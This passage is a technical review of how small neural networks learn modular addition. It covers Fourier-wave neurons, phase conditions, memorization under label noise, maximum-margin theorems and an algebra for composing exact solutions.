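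The two networks differed in their weight penalties as well as their activations. The ReLU network had an ordinary penalty on the size of its weights, while the quadratic network had a penalty based on the cubed length of each neuron's weight vector, which matches a theorem about quadratic networks. The near-perfect result therefore confirms the theorem for that penalty, but does not show that ordinary training produces equally pure waves. A share of 0.9 could come from the shape of the wave rather than from noise, because a perfect square wave has only 81% of its power at its main frequency, and a wave partway between a cosine and a square wave would have about 90%.

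*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports that a neuron's three lists usually share a frequency in the ReLU networks with near-square waves. Over 15 random starts, the strongest frequency was the same in all three lists for 95.9% of the neurons. By chance, about one neuron in 2,300 would match. None of the exceptions had a clear wave, and silencing all neurons without one changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

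### How well the phases agree

In Gromov's trained networks, the phase error φ_u + φ_v − φ_w peaked strongly at zero, and more sharply under AdamW than under gradient descent. If the phases were unrelated, the error would be spread evenly around the circle. The error was even closer to zero in the ReLU networks with near-square waves. Among their neurons with a clear wave, the circular correlation between φ_w and φ_u + φ_v was 0.9986.

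He and colleagues found the same relation, here φ_w = 2φ, in the ReLU network they used for the activation swap. When they plotted 2φ and φ_w against each other, the points lay along the diagonal. All 11 frequencies were present, the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle, and the waves had nearly equal heights.

Near-uniform phases could be independent and random, as in Gromov's formula, or could balance one another, as in the exact networks. He et al. found that the averages of e^(iφ) and its powers were close to zero. This doesn't distinguish the two cases, because independent phases would also give small averages, typically 0.13 in size with about 46 neurons per frequency.

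Gromov's measurements suggest that trained networks have balanced phases. His trained networks reached 100% accuracy at smaller widths than his formula with random phases did. He concludes that the optimizer adjusts the phases together so that the unwanted waves cancel better. The outputs support this. For candidate 6, the Fourier transform of the trained network's logit had peaks only for a + b = 6, while that of the formula's logit also had weak peaks for 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6.

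A test with ReLU networks leads to the same conclusion. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* took the frequencies and phases from its trained networks and rebuilt the weights as pure cosines of equal height. The rebuilt networks were right on 99.96% of the held-out pairs. Networks of the same width, 256, built from cosines with random phases were right on 97.9% of all pairs. Both kinds of network had cosines of equal height and similar spreads of frequencies, so the trained phases probably account for most of the difference.

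| Study | p | Width | Activation | Training method | Share of table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | 97 | Several | x² | Gradient descent, AdamW | About 50% | Phase errors peak at zero; some noise in the spectrum |
| Morwani and colleagues | 71 | 500 | x² | Gradient descent, matching penalty | 100% | Almost all power at one frequency |
| Morwani and colleagues | 71 | 500 | ReLU | Gradient descent, ordinary penalty | 100% | About 90% of power at one frequency |
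| He and colleagues | 23 | 512 | ReLU | AdamW | 100% | Cosines, doubled phases, similar heights |
| *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* | 97 | 256 | ReLU | AdamW | 30% | Near-square waves; phase correlation 0.9986 |

Two of these studies trained networks on every pair, leaving none to test generalization, so the waves in those networks cannot be a by-product of selecting runs that generalized.

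### What "the same solution" could mean

These results bear on Gromov's claim that gradient descent finds his solution. Mohamadi and colleagues dispute this in a footnote but give no measurements there, so we can only ask which claims the published evidence supports.

No trained network can match the formula phase by phase, because the formula's phases are random. Even an exact network's phases are not unique. In an exact network with separate input tables, we can add δ to every φ_u, ε to every φ_v and δ + ε to every φ_w for all the neurons of one frequency, and the phase condition still holds. Each of the seven averages that must be zero is multiplied by a complex number of absolute value 1, so it stays zero, and the network computes exactly the same logits.

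"The same solution" could instead mean the same family of weights, with one frequency per neuron and phases that satisfy the condition. In that sense, the evidence supports Gromov for quadratic networks, and for ReLU networks if other wave shapes count. The phrase could also mean the same frequencies. The formula uses all of them, and so did the two-layer networks in the table whose frequency spread the papers report. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues made significant use of only five out of 56, so the agreement does not extend to every architecture.

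On the strictest reading, a trained network matches the formula only if its phases are independent and its heights are equal. The phases in Gromov's trained networks were not independent, so by this standard one could reasonably say that gradient descent did not find the formula.

Differences in training may also matter. Mohamadi and colleagues added a small penalty on the largest weight in the network. In one of their two tasks, the network received a triple (a, b, c) and had to output p if a + b = c and 0 otherwise. With the penalty, the largest weight stayed roughly constant as p increased, which fits their cosine construction. Without the penalty, a few weights grew with p. Gromov's formula gives all waves the same height, so a few weights outgrowing the others would depart from it.

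The penalty could also change the shape of the waves. For the same largest weight, a square wave's fundamental component has an amplitude 27% higher than a cosine's. Penalizing only the largest weight could therefore favor flat-topped waves. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the footnote.

### Training on wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used wrong answers to separate rule-following from memorization in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, an earlier paper from the group that later found the weights for multiplication. They trained quadratic networks with AdamW and squared error on half the table, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random residues. No rule predicts these replacements, so a network has to memorize them to fit its data.

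Without regularization, the networks fitted nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still got nearly all the test pairs right. To find out how, Doshi and colleagues averaged the inverse participation ratio over each neuron's three weight lists. The averages formed two groups, one high and one low. Removing neurons in order from the lowest ratio stopped the network from reproducing the wrong answers, while test accuracy stayed high. Removing them from the highest ratio lowered test accuracy, but the network still reproduced the wrong answers. The network therefore used the high-ratio cosine neurons to compute the modular rule and the others to memorize the wrong answers.

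Regularization shifted this balance. With suitable weight decay, the low group almost disappeared. The networks then answered the test pairs correctly but matched only about 65% of the training answers, because they gave the true sum where the training answer was wrong. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, left both groups in place but gave the memorizing neurons smaller scaling factors.

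In ReLU networks, wrong answers can hide the rule. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* repeated its experiment with up to 30% wrong answers, then replaced the trained weights with ideal waves: square waves for the inputs and cosines for the outputs. The frequencies and phases came from the trained weights. Accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over 15 random starts, was:

| Wrong training answers | Trained weights | Ideal waves with the trained phases |
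|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

At 30% noise, the trained network's accuracy was below the 1.03% expected from guessing, yet its phases contained almost all the information needed for addition. The replacement takes each output phase from the trained output weights, so it does not impose the phase condition φ_w = φ_u + φ_v. Among neurons with a clear wave, the correlation between φ_w and φ_u + φ_v was at least 0.996 at every noise level, though fewer neurons had a clear wave when more answers were wrong.

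Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained ReLU networks of 17 to 4,097 neurons with AdamW on half the table for p = 113, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in the output weights and kept only that frequency in all three lists. Even with 80% wrong answers, the filtered networks could reach near-perfect test accuracy. Networks made from the discarded frequencies still fitted many of the wrong answers but performed poorly on test pairs.

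The correct answers in that experiment covered only 10% of the full table. The rule was still detectable because the wrong answers were spread over 112 residues, so the true sum was 28 times as likely as any particular wrong answer.

Filtering can succeed even if the phases are only roughly right. If the phase errors are centered on zero, the useful wave is multiplied by the average cosine of the error, but the unwanted waves do not grow. A wider network can make up for the loss. Since 512 ReLU neurons with random phases are enough for p = 97, a network of 4,097 neurons could tolerate an average cosine of about 0.35. High accuracy after filtering therefore shows that the phases contain the rule, but not that each neuron follows it closely. Liu and Lu's phase plot is better evidence of how closely the neurons follow it. In a network of 1,025 neurons with 30% wrong answers, φ_w was close to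 φ_u + φ_v for addition and to φ_u − φ_v for subtraction.

The two label-noise papers disagree about where networks store memorized answers. Doshi and colleagues describe separate groups of neurons for the rule and for the exceptions. Liu and Lu repeated the removal of neurons with low participation ratios and found that it improved test accuracy much less than filtering did. They conclude that most neurons contain some of both the rule and the exceptions. The activation function may partly explain the disagreement, since Doshi and colleagues used the square and Liu and Lu mainly used ReLU. The tests also differed in difficulty, because Doshi and colleagues' networks already had nearly perfect test accuracy, so removing neurons did not have to recover a hidden rule.

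A network with a shared input table gives the same output for (a, b) and (b, a), which limits what it can memorize. Liu and Lu note that such a network cannot fit random wrong answers that differ between the two orders, however wide it is.

### Changing the learning rule

Most of the networks above used similar optimizers and learned by backpropagation, the standard way of computing each weight's gradient. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied both the optimizer and the way of computing gradients. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons for p = 31 on 60% of the table and measured the first hidden layer.

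They estimated how many neurons the layer effectively used from a_j, the length of neuron j's vector of outgoing weights:

(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²

This number equals 256 if all the lengths are the same, and 1 if only one neuron has outgoing weights. Backpropagation with Adam gave about 154. Deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the output toward the target and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity, gave about 235. Backpropagation with Adam gave 254 when Sager and colleagues rescaled every neuron's gradient to the same length.

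The cause is that weight decay in these networks was part of the gradient passed to Adam, so a neuron with a small loss gradient was updated mostly by the decay and shrank. About 84 neurons ended up nearly unused. Rescaling only the decay for each neuron, without changing the loss gradient, spread the computation just as widely. Sager and colleagues also applied the gradient rescaling to networks that had already grokked. The outgoing weights spread over almost the whole layer while test accuracy stayed above 98%.

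The learning rule also changed how many of the 15 frequencies the network relied on. Recovering 95% of the original test accuracy took the 6.7 strongest input frequencies on average for Adam, and 9.3 for deep feedback control. A comparison between ordinary and equalized gradients, both with Adam, shows a similar shift. The figures are test accuracies when the network keeps only some of its input frequencies, either the strongest or a random selection:

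| Frequencies kept | Ordinary, strongest | Ordinary, random | Equalized, strongest | Equalized, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 42% | 23% |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 69% | 43% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 86% | 64% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 93% | 80% |

Sager and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all these networks use the same algorithm. They fitted a sum of waves in a + b − c to the logits of the ordinary and equalized networks, using only the training pairs. The fitted function alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair. This is good evidence that the cosine mechanism is enough to produce the networks' answers, but it doesn't fully describe their outputs. The waves explained 57% of the variance in the logits for ordinary Adam, 42% with equalized gradients and 90% for deep feedback control. The figure for Nanda and colleagues' transformer was 95%. The logits of two Adam networks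 trained on the same data from different initial weights correlated at only 0.45, so even runs of the same method agree far more on the answers than on the logits.

The number of neurons in use affected both pruning and retraining. Sager and colleagues could remove 62% of the ordinary network's neurons, smallest first, before test accuracy fell below 90%, but only 20% of the equalized network's. When retrained on subtraction, the ordinary network reached 90% accuracy after 640 passes through the data and the equalized one after 1,540, compared with 1,410 for a new network. Much of the ordinary network's advantage came from its nearly unused neurons. Training on addition first did not help with multiplication, which took new networks 1,200 passes and pretrained ones at least 1,800. This is probably because, in the formulas, multiplication needs waves in the logarithm of a, which look nothing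 like waves in a.

### From weights to behavior

Comparing weight sizes between networks can be misleading. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the function the network computes. Many unequal wave heights would therefore give identical outputs, so the nearly equal heights that He and colleagues found are a result of training. Frequencies and phases do not change under this rescaling, so they are safer to compare.

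Sager and colleagues checked their neuron counts with two measures that avoid the problem. They multiplied the length of each neuron's outgoing weight vector by its average activity, and they removed neurons one at a time to see how much the right answer's logit changed. When they equalized the gradients, the effective share of the layer rose from 34% to 81% by activity and from 42% to 80% by removal. It had risen from 60% to 99% by outgoing weights alone, which overstated how evenly both networks used their neurons.

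Frequencies and phases alone are not enough to predict a network's answers. In the ReLU networks trained with 30% wrong answers, neurons met the phase condition almost perfectly, but the networks still failed on nearly every held-out pair because other parts of their weights outweighed the cosine mechanism. Measuring weights can rule out a pure lookup table and establish that the parts of the cosine mechanism are present. Showing that the network depends on those parts requires an intervention, such as removing the relevant neurons or frequencies and retesting the network.

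## Why large margins favour one frequency per neuron

A lookup table fits the addition table as well as cosine waves do, yet each neuron in a trained two-layer network usually ends up close to a single frequency. One explanation is that, for weights of the same size, cosine waves separate the right answer from the wrong ones by a larger margin. Morwani and colleagues prove this for quadratic networks under a particular measure of weight size.

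### From a weak penalty to the largest margin

Multiplying every weight of a quadratic network by t multiplies every logit by t³. Once a network classifies all its training pairs correctly, scaling up its weights therefore raises the margin without limit and lowers the cross-entropy towards zero. Comparing networks fairly requires first rescaling each network's weights to norm 1. The margin after rescaling is called the normalized margin, and it depends on the choice of norm.

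A penalty on the norm stops the weights from growing forever. Let R be the norm, γ the normalized margin and λ the strength of the penalty. For small λ, the total loss of a quadratic network behaves roughly like

exp(−R³γ) + λR^r,

where r is a fixed positive power. A network with a larger γ reaches the same cross-entropy at a smaller R, and so incurs a smaller penalty. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, turn this intuition into a theorem. As λ goes to zero, the normalized margin of the network with the lowest total loss converges to the largest value that the architecture allows. The theorem holds for any norm, provided that the outputs scale as a fixed power of the weights and that some network classifies all the training data correctly.

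### The theorem for modular addition

Morwani and colleagues find the largest margin for a norm built from the lengths of the neurons. The length ‖ω_j‖ of neuron j is the square root of the sum of its 3p squared weights, and the norm of the network is

(Σ_j ‖ω_j‖³)^(1/3).

For an odd prime p, the complete addition table and a width of at least 4(p − 1), the largest normalized margin is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)),

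or 0.000288 for p = 97. Every network that reaches this margin has the following properties:

- Each active neuron has a single frequency, and its three weight lists are cosine waves of equal height.
- The phases of each neuron satisfy φ_u + φ_v = φ_w.
- Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one neuron.

The theorem must specify a norm, because without one the margin has no maximum. Liu and Lu leave the norm out when they restate the theorem.

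### Reducing the network to one neuron

The margin is the smallest lead of the right answer over any wrong answer on any input. This minimum is hard to calculate because it depends on all the neurons jointly. Morwani and colleagues therefore replace it with an equally weighted average over all p² inputs and all p − 1 wrong answers. The smallest lead cannot exceed the average lead, so an upper bound on the average is also an upper bound on the margin.

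The average lead is a sum of contributions from the neurons. (It is also the quantity that gradient descent increases at the start of training from very small weights.) Each contribution scales as the cube of the neuron's length, so if M is the largest contribution that a neuron of length 1 can make, neuron j contributes at most M‖ω_j‖³. The cubed lengths add up to at most 1, so the average lead is at most M.

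This step explains the unusual norm. Because the norm sums cubes, spreading the allowed norm across many neurons does not reduce the margin, as long as each neuron has the best possible shape.

It remains to find that shape. A neuron adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the logit of candidate c. The parts u_a² w_c and v_b² w_c each depend on only one input, so by the averaging argument that rules out linear networks they do not affect the average lead. That leaves 2u_a v_b w_c. If U_k, V_k and W_k are the heights of the waves of frequency k in the three weight lists, the neuron's contribution is

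p/(2(p − 1)) · Σ_k U_k V_k W_k cos(φ_u + φ_v − φ_w),

with separate phases for each k. Morwani and colleagues write the same sum as a product of three Fourier coefficients at each frequency. Waves of different frequencies never multiply one another here, since their products average to zero over all inputs.

The squared length of the neuron is (p/2) Σ_k (U_k² + V_k² + W_k²), plus a term for any constant part of the weights, which adds length without increasing the margin. Phases do not affect the length, so the best phases make every cosine equal to 1, which is the phase condition. For a fixed sum of squares, the product of three heights is largest when all three are equal.

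### Why splitting a neuron is expensive

The only remaining choice is how to divide the squared length among frequencies. A frequency with share s of the squared length has waves whose heights are proportional to √s, and it contributes an amount proportional to s^(3/2). If two frequencies each receive half, the total is

2 · (1/2)^(3/2) = 1/√2,

so the neuron loses 29% of its contribution:

| Division of the squared length | Contribution, compared with one frequency |
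|---|---|
| All at one frequency | 100% |
| 90% and 10% | 88.5% |
| Two equal shares | 70.7% |
| Four equal shares | 50% |
| 48 equal shares (all frequencies for p = 97) | 14.4% |

For any share s strictly between 0 and 1, s^(3/2) is smaller than s. The shares add up to 1, so the s^(3/2) terms add up to less than 1 for every split. If the objective multiplied only two weight lists, each share would contribute s, and the total would stay at 1 however the shares were split. The sparsity therefore comes from multiplying three lists.

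A neuron of length 1 with all its weight at one frequency has three waves of height √(2/(3p)). It contributes exactly γ*, so M = γ*.

### A network that reaches the bound

The exact network with eight neurons per frequency attains the upper bound, so the bound is the true maximum. All its neurons have the best shape, so its average lead equals M when its norm is 1. Because its lead is also the same on every input and over every wrong answer, its smallest lead equals the average.

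By the same reasoning, every other network with this margin must also have an average lead of M, so all its active neurons must have the best shape, and all its leads must be equal. Its output is then a multiple of the one-hot target plus a part that is the same for all candidates. The target contains every nonzero frequency, and a neuron can supply a wave in a + b − c only at its own frequency, so each nonzero frequency needs at least one neuron. All these frequencies have equal weight in the target, so the cubed lengths of the neurons at each frequency must sum to 2/(p − 1). The theorem does not state this last condition.

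The best network uses all frequencies but only one per neuron, because combining two frequencies in the same neuron wastes part of its length. Putting them in separate neurons avoids this waste.

The theorem requires a width of 4(p − 1) only so that the eight-neuron design fits. The six-neuron groups of Marchetti and colleagues also consist of neurons with the best shape and give equal leads, so the theorem holds for any width of at least 3(p − 1). For p = 97, that is 288 neurons instead of 384. Wei and colleagues prove in general that the largest normalized margin never falls as a network gets wider. Here it stops rising once it reaches the bound M, which is the same at every width.

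### The margin of a lookup table

In Morwani and colleagues' lookup table with 2p² neurons, each weight list is a single spike, so it has equal power at every frequency. The phases satisfy the phase condition at all frequencies. The table falls short of the largest margin almost entirely because each neuron's power is split among all the frequencies.

Suppose that every nonzero weight in the lookup table has size t, which gives the largest margin for a given norm. The two neurons for an entry then together output 4t³ at that entry, and each has length √3·t. Dividing the margin by the sum of the 2p² cubed lengths gives a normalized margin of 0.385/p². For p = 97 this is 0.000041, or 14.2% of the maximum. (The last row of the table above gives 14.4%; the difference comes from the constant part of each spike.) The lookup table needs a norm of 60.8 to give the right answer a lead of 9.2 on every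 input, while the cosine network needs only 31.7.

Morwani and colleagues conclude that training does not reach such solutions because their margin is lower. That comparison assumes that the network trains on the complete table. With only n training pairs, a lookup table can leave out all the other entries, and its normalized margin on the training data rises to 0.385/n. The cosine network has the same lead on every pair, so its margin does not change. The two are equal at

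n = √2 · √p (p − 1),

which is 1,337 pairs for p = 97, about 14% of the table. With fewer pairs, the lookup table has the larger margin, and the same principle favors memorization. With more pairs, the cosine network beats this particular lookup table, but other networks that memorize might still do better. The theorem does not settle that question, because its averaging argument uses every pair.

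### More operands and other groups

Li and colleagues extend the theorem to S operands, using the activation x^S and a norm that adds up the (S + 1)th powers of the neurons' lengths. The largest normalized margin is

2·S! / ((2S + 2)^((S+1)/2) (p − 1) p^((S−1)/2)),

which agrees with γ* for S = 2. Again, each neuron has one frequency, its output phase is the sum of its input phases, and every frequency occurs.

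The proof follows the same steps, with a product of S + 1 wave heights instead of three. A share s of a neuron's squared length contributes s^((S+1)/2), so splitting the squared length between frequencies reduces the total contribution more as S grows. An equal split between two frequencies leaves 50% of the single-frequency contribution for three operands, 35% for four and 25% for five.

Li and colleagues require a width of 2^(2S−2)(p − 1), which comes from their exact construction. Their theorem proves only that this width is enough, though they sometimes describe it as the number of neurons the network needs. They acknowledge that the bound may not be the tightest. Marchetti and colleagues' exact networks are smaller and their neurons also have the best shape, so a tighter bound is possible.

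Morwani and colleagues prove a similar theorem for some other groups, including the permutations of up to five objects, with irreducible representations (the basic matrix forms of a group) in place of frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single-frequency neurons in networks trained on a generalized form of modular addition.

### Other norms and activations

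He and colleagues call the cubic norm non-standard, since ordinary weight decay corresponds to adding up squared lengths. With squared lengths, the averaging argument no longer identifies the best quadratic network. If n equally long neurons have squared lengths that add up to 1, their average lead is at most M/√n, so only a network with one neuron can reach M, and such a network cannot do modular addition. Mohamadi and colleagues measure margins by the largest weight instead, which leads to a different theorem.

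The theorem also assumes separate input tables for a and b. With a shared table, neurons of the best shape always leave spurious peaks at 2a and 2b, so their leads cannot all be equal.

ReLU outputs scale as the square of the weights, so the ordinary norm lets ReLU neurons share the allowance without loss. However, pure cosines are no longer the best shape. With cosine output weights, square-wave inputs give a larger average lead than cosine inputs, by about 6% even after adjusting for the greater length of square waves. In a wide enough network, all leads can be made equal by adding copies of any neuron with its residues shifted and multiplied by constants. The average lead then determines the largest margin, and no ReLU network that reaches this margin can contain a pure cosine neuron. This fits the near-square waves that appeared in ReLU networks trained with strong weight decay, although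 the best shape could be neither a cosine nor a square wave.

For sine, the argument fails at an earlier step, because scaling a neuron's input weights does not scale its output by a fixed power. Huang and Li construct a sine network with 2p neurons and a margin of p, in which every singular value of the output matrix is √p. They do not prove that this margin is the largest possible.

### What training actually reaches

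The theorem of Wei and colleagues concerns the lowest possible total loss, but gradient descent might not reach it. They also prove that a noisy form of gradient descent approaches the lowest loss in infinitely wide two-layer networks, but this proof requires differentiable neurons whose outputs scale as the square of their weights. Quadratic neurons scale as the cube and ReLU neurons are not differentiable at zero, so neither meets these conditions. Morwani and colleagues summarize results for training without a penalty, which show that if the loss becomes low enough, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. This direction may not give the largest margin overall.

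The best evidence that training can reach the maximum margin is experimental. Morwani and colleagues trained a quadratic network for p = 71 with the matching penalty, and its normalized margin rose to the predicted maximum of about 0.00046. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so they needed an unusual schedule that doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2.

A neuron can end training far from a single frequency when the network has too few neurons and no weight penalty. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studies one ReLU neuron trained on the complete table without weight decay. From some starting weights, the neuron switches off permanently with its Fourier energy spread equally over all frequencies. From others, it keeps growing but responds to only one entry of the table, as in a lookup table. Memana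 notes that the margin theorem does not cover a single neuron. The main construction also starts with the neuron active on exactly one entry. With independent Gaussian weights and p = 97, the probability of such a start is below 10⁻⁵⁰. The result disproves the claim that training always selects one frequency, but it gives little information about typical runs.

The margin theorem also does not explain when the waves appear or why test accuracy can lag behind training accuracy, because it describes only the best network in the limit of a weak penalty. Li and colleagues tried to connect the theorem to grokking. They trained two-layer transformers to add two, three, four or five numbers, and grokking weakened as the number of operands grew. They suggest that harder functions leave less room for the early kernel regime, in which the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features, but they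 acknowledge that their theorem provides only intuition for this. The comparison is also confounded because the modulus changed with the number of operands, from 97 to 31, 11 and 5, and the complete tables ranged from 3,125 to 29,791 entries.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) lists the bias toward large margins as one of four proposed explanations for Fourier features, and says that a precise theory of how these features emerge is still an open problem. The networks trained by He and colleagues developed single-frequency neurons with ReLU, a shared input table and ordinary cross-entropy. The theorem does not cover this combination, and explaining those neurons requires following the weights during training.

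## The algebra of the set of solutions

The margin theorem describes the best networks under one criterion. Many other networks also reach zero squared error, and training could end at any of them. Tian studies this larger set by adding and multiplying whole networks, which makes it possible to build exact solutions from networks that solve only part of the problem.

### The loss in Fourier coefficients

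Tian's network has quadratic neurons and separate input tables, and the loss is the squared error after subtracting the mean of the p outputs. Leaving out constants, each weight list of neuron j is a sum of complex waves:

U[j, a] = Σ_k α_kj e^(2πika/p)

V[j, b] = Σ_k β_kj e^(2πikb/p)

W[c, j] = Σ_k γ_kj e^(−2πikc/p)

Here k runs from 1 to p − 1. The weights are real, so the coefficients at k and p − k are complex conjugates. For a neuron made of cosines, α_kj has angle φ_u, β_kj has angle φ_v, and γ_kj has angle −φ_w because of the minus sign in the last line. The product α_kj β_kj γ_kj is therefore real and positive exactly when the neuron satisfies the phase condition.

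Over the complete addition table, the loss depends on the weights only through sums of such triple products over the neurons. The most important ones are

r_klm = Σ_j α_kj β_lj γ_mj,

which measure how strongly the logits contain the wave in ka + lb − mc. Similar sums, with two α's or two β's, measure the waves that come from u² and v². The loss is

(p − 1)/p + (1/p) Σ_m (−2r_mmm + Σ_{k,l} |r_klm|² + S_m),

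where S_m is never negative and collects the squared contributions of u² and v². The loss is zero exactly when r_mmm = 1 for every m, all the other r's are 0, and every S_m is 0. The number of neurons does not appear in these conditions, so they apply to networks of every width at once.

### Adding and multiplying networks

Tian adds two networks by placing their hidden layers side by side, so a network with three neurons plus one with two gives a network with five. To multiply them, Tian pairs every neuron of one network with every neuron of the other, which gives six neurons in this example. Each pair becomes a new neuron whose coefficients are the products of the old ones at every k (α times α, β times β and γ times γ). If all the neurons have the same single frequency, multiplication adds their phases and multiplies the sizes of their coefficients.

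The order of the neurons in a layer does not matter, so both operations are commutative, and multiplication distributes over addition. The empty network acts as zero, and a single neuron with all its coefficients equal to 1 acts as one. There is no subtraction, because joining hidden layers never removes a neuron. This structure is called a commutative semi-ring, and the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … are another example.

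Every triple-product sum r is compatible with both operations:

r(x + y) = r(x) + r(y)

r(x · y) = r(x) r(y)

The first rule holds because the sum runs over the joined list of neurons. The second holds because each pair of neurons, one from each network, contributes the product of their triple products, and summing over all pairs gives the product of the two networks' sums. A sum that is zero in one network therefore stays zero after multiplication by any other network. An exact solution can be a product of partial ones if each unwanted sum is zero in at least one factor and the useful sum is nonzero in every factor.

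### Six neurons from three and two

At a single frequency, the sums correspond to the nine waves in the expansion of one neuron. Only the wave in a + b − c is useful. Tian's simplest complete composition has one factor with three neurons and another with two neurons.

In the three-neuron factor, each neuron's three coefficients are all 1, all ω or all ω², where ω = e^(2πi/3). The two-neuron factor has coefficients (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1). This factor is the difference of squares from the hand-derived network, so it cancels everything that comes from u² and v².

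| Wave in | Three neurons | Two neurons | Product, six neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| a + b + c | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a − b + c | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a − b − c | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2a − c | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2b − c | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2a + c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2b + c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For p = 3 there is only one nonzero frequency, so these six neurons are a whole network, and its weights are integers:

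| Neuron | Weights for a = 0, 1, 2 | Weights for b = 0, 1, 2 | Weights for c = 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, −1, −1 |
| 2 | −1, −1, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | −1, 2, −1 |
| 3 | −1, 2, −1 | −1, 2, −1 | −1, −1, 2 |
| 4 | 2, −1, −1 | −2, 1, 1 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 5 | −1, −1, 2 | 1, 1, −2 | 1, −2, 1 |
| 6 | −1, 2, −1 | 1, −2, 1 | 1, 1, −2 |

For a = 1 and b = 2, the neurons output 4, 1, 1, 0, 9 and 9. The logits are 24 for candidate 0, which is the right answer, and −12 for the other two. Every other input gives the same pair of values. For larger odd p, a complete network has one such group per frequency.

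The three-neuron factor cannot be any smaller. Tian proves that if one or two neurons cancel the waves in a + b + c, a − b + c and a − b − c, they cancel the useful wave too.

Training can find both the factor and the product. In a network with p = 7 and 20 hidden neurons, each of the three frequencies ended up with exactly six neurons. When Tian removed the part of the loss that penalizes waves in 2a and 2b, each frequency had three.

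### Four neurons, lookup tables and units

Two factors with two neurons each produce a group of four. One example has these phases:

| φ_u | φ_v | φ_w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π/2 | −π/2 | 0 |
| 0 | −π/2 | −π/2 |
| π/2 | π | −π/2 |

This group cancels every unwanted wave except the one that depends only on c. That wave is the same for every input, so it acts as a fixed bias on each candidate, and neurons elsewhere in the network can remove it. Tian uses a single six-neuron group to do this, adding small waves of all the other frequencies to the group's output weights. The complete network has 2p neurons. One neuron with constant input weights could remove the bias instead, which would bring the total to 2p − 1, or 193 for p = 97.

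The output weights of the six correcting neurons contain every frequency, so zero error does not require each neuron to have a single frequency. The margin theorem rules out neurons with more than one frequency, but only in networks with the largest margin.

The operations that produce cosine-wave solutions also produce a lookup table, which solves the task by memorization. The table is the product of two partial solutions with p neurons each, so it has p² neurons, half as many as the table of Morwani and colleagues.

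Tian calls a network a unit if r_kkk = 1 for every k. Multiplying an exact solution by a unit gives another exact solution. Multiplying by a one-neuron unit can shift the phases at each frequency, and multiplying by a unit with m identical neurons replaces every neuron with m weaker copies. Phase shifting and copying neurons, which earlier sections treated separately, are therefore both multiplication by a unit.

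This algebra does not cover the whole solution set. Tian's basic recipe makes every unwanted sum zero separately, which is a stricter condition than minimizing the loss requires. The network with 2p neurons does not follow this recipe, since some of its unwanted sums are nonzero and cancel one another. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025) extends the algebra from finite networks to continuous distributions of neurons and notes that there may be other global minima.

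### How often trained networks match

To compare trained networks with the compositions, Tian trained five networks for each of three moduli. Each had 512 neurons and trained for 10,000 passes on 90% of the table, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁵. For each frequency, Tian collected the neurons with a sizeable coefficient and tried every ordering of them, looking for a way to write the group as a product of two smaller ones. A factor counted as a match if it was within about 10% of a constructed one.

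Every group had either four or six neurons. Nearly all of them factored; the worst case was p = 23, where 5.7% of the six-neuron groups did not. The groups that did factor were of these types:

| p | Groups examined | Four neurons | Six neurons, as in the worked example | Six neurons, another composition | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 55 | 47.1% | 39.8% | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| 71 | 175 | 72.6% | 21.1% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
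| 127 | 315 | 83.0% | 14.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Tian summarizes this as an exact match for about 95% of the solutions. The percentages are of groups, not whole networks, and "exact" means within the tolerance. The constructed factors also contain free angles, so a match identifies a family of solutions that the group belongs to, not a single formula. Still, a match is much stronger evidence than a plot of phase errors, because it accounts for how all the neurons at a frequency fit together.

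Training finds only some of the solutions that the algebra allows. Some valid compositions never appeared in the trained networks, and the free angles clustered at symmetric values although every value gives zero loss. A single formula could not have revealed this bias, because seeing it requires comparing the solutions that training finds with those it does not. Tian leaves the cause open.

### Weight decay and excess width

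Ordinary weight decay favors small groups because replacing a quadratic neuron with m weaker copies multiplies the sum of the squared weights by m^(1/3), so eight copies double it. Tian also proves that if a large exact solution is a smaller exact solution times a unit, a path of zero loss connects the two, so the network could shrink along that path without losing accuracy.

In the experiments, stronger weight decay shifted the groups towards smaller sizes, until all the weights collapsed to zero. Copies don't increase the weight-decay penalty in ReLU networks, which probably explains why the ReLU network that He and colleagues trained kept about 46 neurons per frequency.

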